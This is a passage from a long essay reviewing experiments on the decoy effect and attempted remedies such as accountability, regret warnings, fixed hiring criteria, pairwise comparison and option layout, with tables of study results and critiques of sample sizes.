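| Choosing a job | 29 of 41 (71%) | 28 of 40 (70%) | 18 of 40 (45%) |
| Both tasks | 56 of 82 (68%) | 61 of 80 (76%) | 33 of 80 (41%) |

The table shows how many students chose the target. Again, nobody chose the decoy. The regret warning lowered the target's share by 27 points compared with the control group. The difference was clearly significant, though its 95% confidence interval is wide (roughly 12 to 42 points). Accountability raised the share by 8 points, but this difference was not significant.

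This estimate is very close to Simonson's, so it does not amount to a failure to replicate his finding. If choices of the decoy are left out and the menus averaged, the target's share in his study rises from 63% among students whose choices were confidential to 71% among those held accountable, also 8 points. Detecting a rise of that size with 80% probability would take roughly 500 people in each group, and Connolly and colleagues had about 80. Their result is compatible with no change, a small reduction or an increase larger than Simonson's.

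The overall figure also combines two tasks with different results. Among students choosing a candidate, accountability raised the target's share whichever candidate the decoy favoured. Among those choosing a job, it raised the target's share from 85% to 100% when the decoy favoured the job with the better location, but lowered it from 57% to 40% when the decoy favoured the job with more flexible hours. Accountability therefore made the job with the better location more popular on both menus, a change in taste that cancels out when the results from the two menus are combined.

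### The written accounts

After choosing, every student described how they had decided. Two raters coded the descriptions independently and agreed on at least 96% of the codes in each category. Of the 53 students who noted that the target dominated the decoy, 52 had chosen the target. Of the other 189, 98 (52%) had chosen it, close to the share expected without a decoy effect.

Accountable students pointed out the dominance more often than the control group did (38% against 15%), which fits the idea that they used it as a justification. However, they also wrote much more, typically around 42 words against 12, and any given point is more likely to appear in a longer account. All the students wrote after choosing, so some may have noticed the dominance only when looking for a way to defend their choice.

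The accounts do less to explain the regret result. Connolly and colleagues argue that people who anticipate regret examine the dominance argument and reject it. But 14% of the students who read the warning mentioned dominance, almost the same proportion as in the control group. Since nearly everyone who mentioned it chose the target, we can calculate the target's share among the other students. It was about 63% in both the control and accountable groups, but only about a third in the regret group.

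The warning therefore had most of its effect on people who never mentioned the dominance argument. They may have considered and dismissed it, or the warning may have worked in some other way.

The students also rated their concerns from 1 to 5. Concern with justifying the choice to others averaged 3.7 in the accountable group and about 3.0 in the control group. Concern with justifying it to oneself averaged 4.4 in the group warned about regret and 3.5 in the control group. Students more concerned about others were more likely to have chosen the target, while those more concerned about satisfying themselves were less likely to have chosen it. How much students reported thinking about regret and self-blame did not predict their choice.

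These ratings support the theory that people are stricter with themselves than with an audience. The students who read the warning also reported trying harder than the control group, so the benefit may have come from extra effort as well as from a stricter standard. Effort alone is an unlikely explanation, because the students in Simonson's transcripts often reached the target through long deliberation.

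### How far to trust the regret result

Only 49% of the accountable students said they had expected to explain their choice, compared with 20% of the control group. Many may have thought an interview unlikely, since the instructions said only some students would be interviewed. Of the 39 accountable students who expected to explain their choice, 37 (95%) chose the target. This result may not show the true effect of accountability when people believe the instructions.

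That would be a mistake, because the researchers did not assign belief at random and asked about it only after the choice. The other 41 accountable students chose the target 24 times (59%), less often than the control group (68%). The instruction is unlikely to have lowered that rate among people who ignored it. More probably, the students who expected to explain themselves differed from the others in some way that also affected their choices.

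The second experiment always showed all three groups the competitor first, the target second and the decoy third, to make the target and decoy easy to compare. If people tend to pick the middle row of a table, some of the control group's apparent decoy effect was a preference for that position. The comparison between groups is safer because the layout was the same for each.

The regret group's share of 41% was not significantly below 50%, so the difference may be due to chance. But the warning told people that they might wish they had chosen something else, which could have made them distrust whichever option looked like the obvious winner. Neither experiment included a clearly better option, so they cannot show whether the warning improves decisions.

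Connolly and colleagues describe other work in which anticipated regret changed behaviour, not always for the better. Reb found in 2008 that it led people to search for more information and think more carefully. In a 1992 experiment by Simonson, people who thought about later regret more often bought a reputable, expensive product instead of a cheaper one from an unknown brand. Because a famous name also offers an easy justification, a regret warning might weaken a decoy's influence while strengthening the preference for well-known brands.

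The second experiment was partly a replication of the first, but the same team ran both on American business students. It is unclear whether anyone outside the team has replicated the result. The warning is easy to give and its measured benefit was large, so it is worth testing again on a few hundred people, varying the order of the options and making one option better than the other.

### When accountability reduces other biases

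Accountability has reduced bias more reliably outside decoy experiments. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed research on when accountability weakens a bias, has no effect on it or makes it worse. The outcome depends largely on what people know about their audience.

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger tested a theory of how people respond when they must justify their views to others. People who know their audience's views tend to adopt them, because agreeing is the easiest way to gain approval. If they don't know those views and haven't yet taken a position, they think more flexibly and anticipate objections. If they have already committed to a position, they put most of their effort into defending it.

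The timing of the notice matters for the same reason. Tetlock found that when people learn before seeing the evidence that they will be held accountable, they often search for objections in this way, which he calls "preemptive self-criticism". Someone who learns afterwards may already have a view to defend. He also told Government Executive that people should not feel pressure to justify what they have previously said or done.

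Under suitable conditions, accountability reduces several biases. Simonson cites Tetlock's findings that accountable people gave less undue weight to early information and were less overconfident. In *Accountability and the quality of regulatory judgment processes*, an experiment with professional regulators and students, accountability improved the regulators' recall. The accountable regulators also showed no recency bias, the tendency to give too much weight to the latest information.

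Accountability sometimes fails. Hall (2015) lists studies linking it to more age stereotyping, wasted resources and flawed performance evaluations. In the experiment reported in *Do the Right Thing*, accountability changed how advertising managers weighed research against their own judgment, and the change differed between departments. This may be because people in a real workplace usually have some idea of what their colleagues want to hear.

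The effect of accountability also depends on whether the audience judges the process or the outcome. Patil and colleagues report that process accountability has usually worked better in laboratory experiments. It made people less likely to keep investing in a failing project because of what they had already spent, and it improved their estimates of probability. One explanation is that it directs attention to how to decide, whereas a demand for good results adds stress without guidance.

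Process accountability has also helped groups. *The anchoring-bias in groups* found that it reduced anchoring, the pull of a previously seen number on a later estimate. Scholten and colleagues (2007) found that groups accountable for their process more often repeated information that only some members had at the start, and more often chose the correct option. Members could find that option by pooling their facts, whereas a standard decoy menu has no correct option and shows everyone all the facts.

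A later meta-analysis, *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022), is less favourable to process accountability. It combined nine experiments and found no significant overall difference between process and outcome accountability. People performed better under process accountability on simple tasks, by 0.96 standard deviations, and better under outcome accountability on complex ones, by 0.48. Results varied widely even within these categories, and only three experiments were classed as simple. The listed group sizes add up to 1,362 people, but the reported total is 1,080, so the exact figures may be unreliable.

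None of the nine experiments tested decoys. A menu of three options with two attributes each is about as simple as a choice task can be, so the meta-analysis would suggest using process accountability. But Slaughter and colleagues found the decoy effect under process accountability.

### Why the usual conditions fail with decoys

The decoy experiments met most of the conditions under which accountability reduces other biases. Simonson's students did not know their classmates' tastes and were told before choosing that they would be evaluated. Slaughter and colleagues asked people to justify their decision process. Connolly and colleagues combined advance notice, an unfamiliar evaluator and a request to explain the decision process, and still found the decoy effect.

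Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability does not reduce biases that come purely from not knowing a formal rule of decision-making. Connolly and colleagues suggest that the irrelevance of dominated options may be such a rule. A shopper who doesn't know that the third beer should not affect the choice between the other two will not learn this just from expecting to explain the choice. Ignorance of the rule can explain why accountability fails to help, but not why it would make the effect larger.

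Simonson's explanation also accounts for the increase. Someone who does not know the audience's tastes cannot safely argue that quality matters more than price, because the audience may disagree. In his beer menu, the cheap beer costs less than the decoy and has the same quality rating, which is true whatever the audience's tastes. Uncertainty about the audience, which encourages self-criticism in other tasks, therefore makes the comparison with the decoy a more attractive argument. If the chooser knows that the audience cares mostly about quality, they can appeal to that instead, and Simonson expects such knowledge to override the decoy in many cases.

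It is hard to tell whether accountable people come to prefer the target or just think it is safer to write down. A National Academies chapter on intelligence analysts draws the same distinction between changing what analysts say they think and changing how they think. Simonson found a decoy effect among students who expected complete confidentiality, so concern about an audience cannot fully explain the effect. The additional effect among accountable students could reflect a change in what they preferred or in what they reported, because the choices he measured were the ones they expected the class to see.

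These experiments also lacked an agreed view of what a good decision process looks like, which many organisations have. Patil and colleagues consider this a major limitation of the laboratory research. Participants had to guess which reasons would count, whereas a hiring panel might know in advance that its reviewer will reject "better than the third candidate" as a reason for choosing between the first two. The panel would then be accountable for its process in a different sense. Patil and colleagues also warn that clear standards may lead people to follow an approved procedure even when it is a bad one.

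## Experiments on fixing criteria before seeing the options

A hiring panel can guard against choosing for weak reasons by agreeing on its criteria and their weights before it sees any applicants. This should stop members from changing the criteria to suit an applicant they already favour. In the best-known experiment, setting criteria in advance removed a bias against women, but a larger study later failed to find that bias. An experiment on how people read scientific evidence provides better support for the method. Experiments with decoys are less encouraging, because stating a priority changed which added candidates influenced evaluators but did not eliminate that influence.

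### Fitting the criteria to the applicant

Suppose a man and a woman apply to become police chief. One is tough and has worked in rough neighbourhoods, and the other communicates well and can run an office. An evaluator who would rather appoint a man can judge both applicants' abilities accurately and still favour him, by deciding that toughness matters most if he is the tough one, or that communication matters most if he is the good communicator.

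Uhlmann and Cohen reported this pattern in 2005. According to *Creative destruction in science* (Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, 2020), the original study found that the applicant's gender changed which criteria evaluators endorsed but not how they saw the applicant's characteristics. Evaluators who shifted the criteria in men's favour also considered themselves more objective. They could justify their choice with a real qualification, so they had little reason to suspect themselves of discriminating.

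In the third experiment of the 2005 paper, 117 people each evaluated one applicant for police chief, either a man or a woman. Some rated the importance of the hiring criteria before learning the applicant's gender. The table shows the average ratings that men gave.

| | Male applicant | Female applicant | Male advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria not rated first | 6.06 | 4.53 | 1.53 |
| Criteria rated first | 5.07 | 5.31 | −0.24 |

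Committing to criteria lowered the man's rating by about a point and raised the woman's by about three quarters of a point, reducing the man's advantage by 1.77 points.

The estimate of commitment's benefit is very imprecise. If about half the participants were men and Uhlmann and Cohen divided them evenly, each average comes from roughly 15 people. With groups that small, the study would have an 80% chance of finding a significant result only if commitment changed the gap by about 1.4 standard deviations or more. Few remedies in psychology have effects that large, so the measured benefit is probably exaggerated.

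The experiment also differs from a decoy test because each person judged a single applicant, with no rival or dominated option. The men's preference came from something they knew about the applicant and should have ignored. A beer shopper has no such preference at first, and leans towards the cheap beer only after seeing the third bottle.

### A larger study without the original bias

Tierney and colleagues, including Uhlmann, reran the first experiment of the 2005 paper and a 2007 experiment in which evaluators relied more on gender stereotypes after researchers made them feel objective. The team planned to recruit thousands of people through a survey firm and registered its analyses in advance.

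Men favoured the female applicant for police chief by 0.128 standard deviations, and women showed almost no preference, so the original bias did not reappear. Of the 194 researchers who forecast the results, 184 predicted that men would favour the male applicant, and the average forecast was an advantage of 0.357 standard deviations for him.

The applicant's gender also had no overall effect on the criteria. Evaluators who thought themselves especially objective did shift their criteria, but in favour of women. Making men feel objective led them to rate women more favourably, the reverse of the 2007 result.

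Tierney and colleagues think some participants may have recognised the study's purpose. People who had taken part in similar research tended to favour women, as did people who strongly rejected sexist beliefs. Men were also less favourable to the female applicant after a task that threatened their self-image. The researchers suggest that men usually corrected their ratings for fear of appearing sexist and did so less when they felt threatened, but call this explanation highly speculative.

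The new study weakens the case for commitment, though it did not test commitment itself. The 2005 result depends on a large bias in the group that did not commit. If that bias was partly due to chance, so was the apparent benefit of commitment. Detecting a difference as small as the one in the new study would take about 960 people in each of two groups, and the original study had perhaps 15 in each.

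Both results could also have been correct when they were obtained, since more than a decade separated the studies and attitudes to women at work changed in between. If evaluators now shift their criteria to favour women, setting criteria in advance would still be useful, because it does not depend on which gender they favour. A repeat of the commitment experiment would need a setting where people still shift their criteria, and the police chief scenario may no longer be one.

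### Judging a method before its results

People can adjust their standards for evidence in the same way. Someone who believes children do better at home than in day care may accept a research method when its result supports that belief and criticise the same method when it does not. *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs* (Ebersole, 2019) tested whether judging the methods before seeing the results would prevent this.

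The experiment included 1,514 adults, with an average age of 51. They read about two studies comparing home care with day care. One study used random assignment, and the other used statistical matching, which compares children who are similar in other respects. Some participants said which method they considered more valid before learning the results, while the rest judged the methods after seeing them.

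Participants who had not committed tended to reject the method and findings of whichever study contradicted their beliefs. Commitment eliminated the relation between participants' initial beliefs and their evaluations of the evidence. Participants who committed also changed their beliefs about child care more than the others did after reading the results.

The change in beliefs is the more informative finding, because the design itself prevents people's opinion of a method from being biased by results they have not yet seen. People could still disregard that opinion when the results are unwelcome, but the greater change in beliefs suggests that they followed it, at least in part.

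In the hiring experiment, gender cannot influence how evaluators rate the criteria if they do so before learning the applicant's gender, but they can still ignore those criteria when they judge the applicant. Likewise, a decoy cannot affect how much a shopper values quality if the shopper decides this before seeing the options. The experiment needs to test whether the shopper then follows that decision when choosing.

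Ebersole found a similar benefit from committing to predictions. People predicted their performance on a difficult anagram task either before or after doing it. Those who predicted beforehand were less accurate, and they then revised their opinion of their own verbal ability more. Those who predicted afterwards could adjust their prediction to fit their result, which left a smaller gap to explain.

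Tierney and colleagues reanalysed the child-care data to find out whether people were defending what they believed or what they wanted to be true. They looked at people who thought home care was better but used or planned to use day care. A 2011 experiment had found that such people judged evidence according to their wishes, but in Ebersole's larger sample they judged it according to their beliefs. Parents, who had more at stake, were no more biased than people who only intended to have children.

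This matters for decoys because a person choosing between two unfamiliar beers has no strong wish for either to turn out better. If commitment worked only by restraining wishful thinking, it would help little with that choice. The reanalysis suggests that commitment can also help when people interpret something ambiguous in light of what they already think. This may not apply to decoys, however, because a preference created seconds ago by adding a third beer differs from a belief held for years.

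### When adjusting the standard is reasonable

An unexpected result can be a good reason to doubt a method. Suppose someone is 90% sure that home care is better than day care. They think a method is equally likely to be good (right 80% of the time) or worthless (right 50% of the time). A good method would then favour home care with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and day care with probability 0.26. A worthless method would favour each option half the time.

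If the study favours day care, the probability that the method is good falls from 50% to 0.26 ÷ (0.26 + 0.50) = 34%. If it favours home care, the probability rises to 0.74 ÷ (0.74 + 0.50) = 60%. This person makes no error in trusting the method less after an unwelcome result. Tierney and colleagues accept that judging evidence in light of prior beliefs is arguably compatible with rational thinking.

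Ebersole's result shows that committing in advance makes people rely less on their prior beliefs, which improves their conclusions only if they were relying on those beliefs too much. The same caution applies to decoys that carry information about the market. However, a dominated beer is usually a much weaker reason to change one's criteria than a surprising result is to doubt an experiment's method.

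### Decoy candidates and a stated priority

The hiring experiments that Behavioral Scientist summarised come closer to a test with decoys. *Social Decoys* gives the full results of all seven, which had 6,312 participants in total. Most asked people recruited online to imagine hiring a consultant. One of the two main candidates was stronger in aptitude and the other in attitude. In some conditions, the researchers added one of two kinds of third candidate. The approximate scores out of 20 were as follows.

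| Candidate | Aptitude | Attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Able | 13 | 7 |
| Warm | 7 | 13 |
| Dominated decoy favouring the warm candidate | 5 | 12 |
| Extreme warm candidate | 2 | 18 |

The researchers also used mirror images of the last two to favour the able candidate. Only the dominated candidates are decoys in the usual sense. The extreme candidates make one of the main candidates look like a compromise, but they are not dominated. The warm candidate, for example, does not dominate one who is even warmer.

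When the evaluators received no instruction about priorities and all the candidates were men, only the warm candidate gained from an added candidate. In one experiment with 800 people, the dominated decoy raised his rating from 5.24 to 5.53 out of 7, although the increase was only borderline significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The corresponding decoy did not significantly raise the able candidate's rating. The researchers suspected that people hiring a consultant already gave most weight to aptitude, so another able candidate could not draw much more attention to aptitude.

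They tested this by telling evaluators, before they saw the candidates, that the company wanted them to weigh one attribute heavily. For half the evaluators this was aptitude, and for the other half it was attitude. After exclusions, there were 1,517 participants. For each added candidate, the table shows the rating of the candidate it should have helped, first without the addition and then with it.

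| Added candidate | Candidate it should help | Aptitude stressed | Attitude stressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominated decoy | Warm | 4.62 → 5.05 | 5.92 → 6.15 |
| Extreme warm candidate | Warm | 4.62 → 5.19 | 5.92 → 5.87 |
| Dominated decoy | Able | 6.11 → 6.15 | 4.38 → 4.39 |
| Extreme able candidate | Able | 6.11 → 5.91 | 4.38 → 5.01 |

Three of these changes were significant. When aptitude was stressed, adding either the dominated decoy or the extreme candidate helped the warm candidate. When attitude was stressed, adding the extreme candidate helped the able candidate. The researchers concluded that an added candidate works by drawing attention to an attribute that evaluators would otherwise neglect.

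The results for dominated decoys fit that conclusion less well. The decoy favouring the able candidate barely changed his rating under either instruction. Even when attitude was the priority, the decoy favouring the warm candidate significantly lowered the able candidate's rating, from 4.38 to 4.05, and the warm candidate's lead grew from 1.54 to 2.10 points. The reversal therefore came from the extreme candidates, while the dominated decoy favouring the warm candidate helped that candidate whichever attribute the company preferred.

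Some of the pattern may also reflect the limits of the scale, since the able candidate already averaged 6.11 out of 7 when aptitude was the priority and his rating had little room to rise. Evaluators also rated the added candidate before the other two, an order the researchers had chosen in their first experiment to anchor the later ratings. Giving one person a low score may make an evaluator more generous to the next, so the effect might not appear if the candidates were scored in another order.

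Every group in the experiment was given a priority, so the results cannot show directly whether the instruction weakened the decoys. As a rough comparison, the dominated decoy raised the warm candidate's rating by 0.29 points in the earlier experiment with 800 people, and by 0.43 points in this experiment when the company had stressed aptitude. The samples were separate and the difference could easily be due to chance, but we see no sign that stating a priority reduced the effect.

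An evaluator who sees two warm candidates on a shortlist might reasonably infer that the company wants warmth. Stating the company's priority should have removed this explanation, since the evaluator then has little reason to infer it from the shortlist, but the added candidates still changed the ratings.

Many participants also could not correctly say afterwards which attribute the company had stressed. The researchers excluded these 728 people, nearly a third of those who had rated every candidate, and partly blamed the similarity of the words "aptitude" and "attitude" for the errors. The published results therefore describe people who remembered the instruction and were probably more attentive than a typical evaluator.

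### Setting weights before a menu with a decoy

In *Social Decoys*, the company chose which attribute to prioritize and only asked evaluators to weigh it heavily. Evaluators didn't choose the weights in Highhouse's 1996 experiment either, where job candidates differed in their interview and promotability ratings. The decoy effect persisted in that experiment even though the weights were set beforehand. Neither experiment shows what happens when people choose their own weights, and people might feel more bound by a rule they had made themselves.

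Carlson and Bond found that thinking about attribute levels beforehand removed the decoy effect. This is the strongest reason to expect criteria set in advance to work against decoys, but only if the criteria include values for particular levels.

In a direct test, researchers would ask some people to state a rule before seeing any beers, such as how many cents a point of quality is worth. They would then vary which of the two beers the decoy favored, and record both what people chose and what they would have chosen by following their own rule.

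The benefit would depend on how many people followed their rule. Suppose the decoy effect is normally 15 points, 70% of people apply their rule exactly and the other 30% ignore it. If both groups would otherwise be equally susceptible to decoys, the overall effect falls to 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 points. It would fall less if the people most susceptible to decoys were also the most likely to ignore their rule.

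Such an experiment should include a group for whom a computer applies the rule. This would remove any decoy effect in that group, except when options tie under the rule, but it would show whether people are content with the result. If many asked to overrule the computer in favour of the target, people probably wouldn't follow a written rule on their own. If they asked to overrule it equally often in favour of either beer, the rule probably left out something they cared about.

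### Criteria that do not bind

The simplest way for advance criteria to fail is to be too vague. "Quality matters more than price" doesn't settle the choice between the two beers, because it leaves open whether 20 points of quality are worth 80 cents. A range of 3 to 5 cents a point doesn't settle it either, because the low end favours the cheaper beer and the high end favours the better one. Rough priorities leave the choice open when the two good options are close in value, which is also when decoys have the most influence. A fixed percentage weight can be too vague as well, if the scoring method rescales each attribute to the options present.

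Hiring criteria often have the same gap. A panel that has agreed to look for "leadership" can still decide what the word means after it sees who has applied. It could count one applicant's military service or another's years of running a small charity. A detailed rubric would prevent this.

### Biased criteria

People who commit to criteria in advance also commit to any bias in them. In the 2005 experiment, evaluators rated the criteria without knowing the applicant's gender. But a panel that already knows who is likely to apply can choose criteria that suit its favourite and later point out that it fixed them in advance. Even a panel with no favourite can give too much weight to a quality that one group has had more opportunity to acquire, or that has little to do with success in the job.

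*Social Decoys* shows that the choice of criteria can strongly affect how candidates are rated. With no third candidate present, the able candidate led by 1.49 points when the company stressed aptitude and trailed by 1.54 when it stressed attitude. Changing the one sentence that set this emphasis moved the gap by about 3 points, whereas no added candidate changed the rating of the candidate it was expected to help by more than 0.63. Behavioral Scientist notes that a company can create the same kind of emphasis in a job description. Someone trying to steer the decision would therefore gain far more by writing the criteria than by adding a decoy.

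For this reason, the people who draw up the shortlist should not be the only ones who set the weights. A panel could also test its criteria on past or invented applicants before the real applications arrive. If the criteria rank an obviously unsuitable person first, the panel can correct the criteria without knowing which current applicant the change will help.

### Weights that people abandon

Even people with clear priorities do not always follow them once they see the options. *Social Decoys* describes a 2004 experiment by Norton, Vandello and Darley in which people chose among five candidates for an engineering job. The two best candidates were a man and a woman, one with more education and the other with more experience. Participants considered education more important, yet they usually chose the man, even when he was the less educated of the two. The students in Simonson's transcripts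 also often made choices that contradicted their own importance ratings.

People may drift from their priorities without trying to justify anything. The last two experiments in *Social Decoys* used only two candidates, whom participants compared 30 times on one attribute or the other. In the final experiment, everyone saw the same résumé facts, but some people saw each fact about competence four times and each fact about warmth once. They rated the competent candidate 6.21 and the warm one 4.50. When the warmth facts were repeated instead, the ratings were 4.55 and 6.22. With equal exposure, both candidates averaged 5.43.

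Nearly half the sample had experience evaluating résumés, and they responded in much the same way. The effect was much smaller in the previous experiment, which used simple scores instead of résumé facts, and repeating the warmth scores there did not put the warm candidate ahead. Nobody in either experiment had committed to weights, so the results do not show that repetition can overcome a commitment. They do suggest that a panel should watch how it divides its time, because members who agree to weight two attributes equally may change that weighting if they spend most of the meeting discussing one.

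A panel can reduce this risk by calculating the totals from its agreed weights before anyone proposes a winner. Members who want to depart from the ranking then have to argue against a result everyone can see, and the panel can track how often it makes exceptions and for whom. The calculation will not help if members adjust the scores to get the total they want, so they also need to settle the scores before they see the totals.

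### Information that the criteria leave out

Nobody can list every relevant attribute in advance. An applicant for police chief may speak the main language of a neighbourhood where the police have few contacts, or the more expensive beer may turn out to be past its date. A panel or shopper who refuses to consider anything outside the original list will sometimes make a worse choice that looks disciplined. The hiring and decoy experiments could not show this problem, because participants saw only a few attributes chosen by the researchers and no candidate was clearly the right choice.

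Letting the panel change its criteria brings back the original problem, since anyone who wants a particular applicant can find a new criterion that the applicant meets. A reasonable compromise is to let the panel add a criterion if it writes down the reason and rescores every applicant on it. To check for a decoy effect specifically, the panel can ask before changing its criteria whether it would make the same change if the third candidate withdrew. Language skills would still matter to the police force, but an argument based on beating the third candidate would no longer apply.

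## Experiments on comparison format and delay

A panel that has agreed on its criteria still has to decide whether to consider the candidates all together, in pairs or one at a time, and how long to take. The only format certain to prevent the decoy effect is one that removes the decoy before the comparison begins. In other formats, the result can depend on details such as which two options are shown side by side. There is less evidence on delay. Experimenters have varied how long people look at a menu with a decoy, but only by seconds, and Gaudeul and Crosetto (2023) report in *Fast, Then Slow* that nobody had yet tried making people wait.

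### Pairs with and without the decoy

Showing every shopper only the target and competitor beers eliminates the decoy effect by definition, because a third beer they never see cannot influence their choice.

Finding the decoy is usually easy. A clerk or a spreadsheet can remove every option that another option dominates, without weighting the attributes or guessing what the seller wants. This rule misses options that are almost dominated. In the beer example, a third beer priced at $1.79 and rated 30 would stay on the list because it is one cent cheaper than the target, although hardly anyone would want it. The rule works best if someone other than the chooser applies it, since a person who has seen the decoy may already lean towards the target.

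Comparing options in a series of pairs is less safe when the decoy is included. Suppose shoppers split evenly between the cheap beer and the expensive one, and everyone prefers the cheap beer to the decoy. The decoy costs less than the expensive beer, so suppose shoppers choose it over the expensive beer 20% of the time. The table shows how often each beer wins overall if the comparisons are independent.

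| Procedure | Cheap beer (target) | Expensive beer (competitor) | Decoy | Three-way tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target against competitor only | 50% | 50% | – | – |
| Knockout, starting with target against decoy | 50% | 50% | 0% | – |
| Knockout, starting with competitor against decoy | 60% | 40% | 0% | – |
| Knockout, starting with target against competitor | 50% | 40% | 10% | – |
| All three pairs, most wins | 50% | 40% | 0% | 10% |

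The target comes out ahead in the last three procedures because it never loses to the decoy, while the competitor sometimes does. The direct comparison between the target and the competitor is still an even split. Some ways of turning pairwise judgments into scores add other distortions, such as rank reversal in the analytic hierarchy process. Removing dominated options before the first comparison avoids both problems in this example.

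### How clearly each option beats the decoy

The 20% in that example is invented, but Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava measured a similar gap in *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*. They used shapes instead of products so that every question had a right answer. On some trials, students chose the larger of two rectangles. On others, they saw two black star shapes, imagined them as drawings in sand, and chose the one that would need less sand added to become a perfect square.

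Each pair contained the decoy and either the target or the competitor. The target and competitor were equally good by calculation, and the decoy was worse than both. The 61 students in the analysis beat chance on both kinds of pair, but with stars they answered correctly 18 percentage points more often when the decoy appeared with the target than with the competitor. With rectangles, the difference was 8.5 points.

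The target is easier to compare with the decoy than the competitor is, because it resembles the decoy. For example, a target rectangle might be 10 units wide and 5 high, a competitor 5 wide and 10 high, and a decoy 10 wide and 4 high. The decoy is clearly smaller than the target, because it is just as wide but not as high. Comparing the decoy with the competitor means weighing its extra width against its lesser height, or working out that its area is 40 and the competitor's is 50.

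If this difference in clarity produces the decoy effect, the effect should be larger with stars than with rectangles when all three shapes appear together. Rath and colleagues tested this with the shapes at the corners of a triangle. The target's average share was 53.7% among 42 students who saw stars, significantly above the 50% expected without an effect. Among 68 people who saw rectangles, it was 50.0%, and the data were about seven times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one.

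The comparison supports their explanation but does not rule out others, because the two kinds of shape also came with different questions. The effect with stars was also small. On the same kind of measure, the target's share in Simonson's confidential group was 63%.

Rath and colleagues' explanation might also account for a well-known failure to find the decoy effect. In a 2021 study, Trendl and colleagues had people choose among real films, with decoys that the participants had rated at least three points lower than both other films on a seven-point scale. People chose the decoy only 4.3% of the time, so they knew it was worse, but it had no effect on the choice between the other two. Trendl and colleagues concluded that the decoy effect is limited to stylised options with clearly defined attributes. Rath and colleagues reply that both films clearly beat the decoy, so it gave neither an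 advantage. They proposed this after the fact, and a direct test would need decoys that only one of the other two films clearly beats.

According to *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli*, the decoy effect is large when options appear as numbers or as graphs of numbers, but it has very rarely appeared with pictures of objects or the objects themselves. Pictures are not necessarily a good remedy, because if they work by hiding that the decoy is worse, they may also hide real differences between the good options.

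A better approach makes the decoy's inferiority to the competitor as obvious as its inferiority to the target. Suppose a shopper values a point of quality at 4 cents, the rate at which the two original beers tie. Subtracting each beer's price from the value of its quality leaves 20 cents for the cheap beer, 20 cents for the expensive one and minus 60 cents for the decoy. The decoy is now 80 cents worse than either of them, so the cheap beer is no longer the only one that clearly beats it.

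Rath and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the decoy effect shrank or disappeared when people could compare the attributes on a common scale. They suggest that people then combine the attributes into one value before comparing options. Shops do something similar when they print a price per litre next to the price of the bottle. A price per litre still leaves out quality, so it helps most with goods that differ only in price and size.

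### Layout on the screen

In 2013, Trueblood and colleagues found the usual decoy effect with three rectangles in a row. In 2018, Spektor and colleagues placed the rectangles in a triangle and found the reverse, with the decoy helping the competitor. Trueblood, Murrow and colleagues (2023) use changes in spatial layout to illustrate why context effects are widespread yet elusive. Their model explains reversals by how people divide their attention. If people spend more of it comparing dissimilar options, the competitor benefits from comparing favorably with the decoy.

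Rath and colleagues asked 42 students to compare pairs of rectangles and rate the difficulty from 1 (extremely easy) to 7 (extremely difficult). The rectangles were either side by side or diagonal to each other, as they would be in a triangular arrangement.

| Pair | Side by side | Diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| Target and decoy | 3.38 | 3.94 |
| Competitor and decoy | 4.09 | 4.35 |

Pairs containing the target felt easier than pairs containing the competitor, by 0.71 points side by side and 0.41 on the diagonal. Placing rectangles in a row might therefore produce a decoy effect because it makes it especially easy to see that the target is better than the decoy. The students' accuracy supports this explanation less well. They were right about 87% of the time with the target and 85% with the competitor, a difference that could easily be due to chance, whereas the earlier experiment found a clear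 gap for rectangles.

An earlier draft of the same research, *Pair-wise Comparison Difficulty Mediates the Attraction Effect*, reports a more direct test of layout, in which 36 people chose the largest of three rectangles arranged in a triangle. The target's share of choices depended on which two rectangles were side by side along the base.

| Pair along the base | Target's share |
|---|---|
| Target and decoy | 56.4% |
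| Target and competitor | 52.2% |
| Competitor and decoy | 44.5% |

Putting the decoy beside the competitor reversed the effect, presumably because people noticed that the competitor was bigger and favored it. The overall average was 51.1%, not significantly different from 50%, so an average effect close to zero can result from two opposite effects. The decoy's position mattered much less with stars.

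These figures need a larger replication, because the sample was small and the results for the top and bottom rows were only just significant. Rath and colleagues later ran the larger rectangle experiment that gave an average of exactly 50%. They also reanalysed a 2022 data set in which Spektor and colleagues had reported a reversal with bars, and found no reliable effect in either direction after accounting for the other features of the design.

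Shuffling the options' positions would stop a website or shortlist from always placing the decoy next to the option its author prefers. Across many shoppers, the effects of favourable and unfavourable layouts would partly cancel out, but each shopper would still see only one layout and could still be biased by it.

Showing the options one after another does not remove the bias either. In one set of experiments, some orders produced the usual decoy effect and others reversed it. A model in which people partly forget the earlier options fitted the results well.

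### Judging options together or one at a time

A decoy works through comparison, so judging each option on its own might seem safer. Some other biases, however, are worse without a comparison.

In *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias*, Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman (2016) showed that comparison format can affect the use of gender stereotypes. Evaluators chose people for a maths or word task, knowing each candidate's gender and past score, and earned more if the person they chose did well. Some saw a single candidate and could accept that person or take someone at random from a pool. Others saw a man and a woman together.

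Evaluators who saw one candidate relied on stereotypes, favouring men for maths and women for the word task, while those who saw two relied on past performance. A single score is hard to judge without knowing what a good score is, so evaluators may use their beliefs about men and women instead. With two scores, they can see which is higher.

Hsee had found the same pattern with products in a 1996 experiment, which asked people how much they would pay for used music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more for the smaller, intact one (about $24, against $20 for the larger). People who saw both offered more for the larger one (about $27, against $19 for the smaller). Hsee's explanation, which he calls the evaluability hypothesis, is that few people know how many entries a music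 dictionary should have, so they find that number hard to judge without a comparison, while a torn cover is easy to judge on its own.

Separate evaluation can even make people prefer a dominated option. Hsee reported in 1998 that people valued a set of 24 intact pieces of dinnerware more highly than a set with the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones that could be thrown away. Birnbaum and colleagues found in 1992 that people sometimes valued a gamble with a 95% chance of $96 and a 5% chance of nothing more highly than one with a 95% chance of $96 and a 5% chance of $24.

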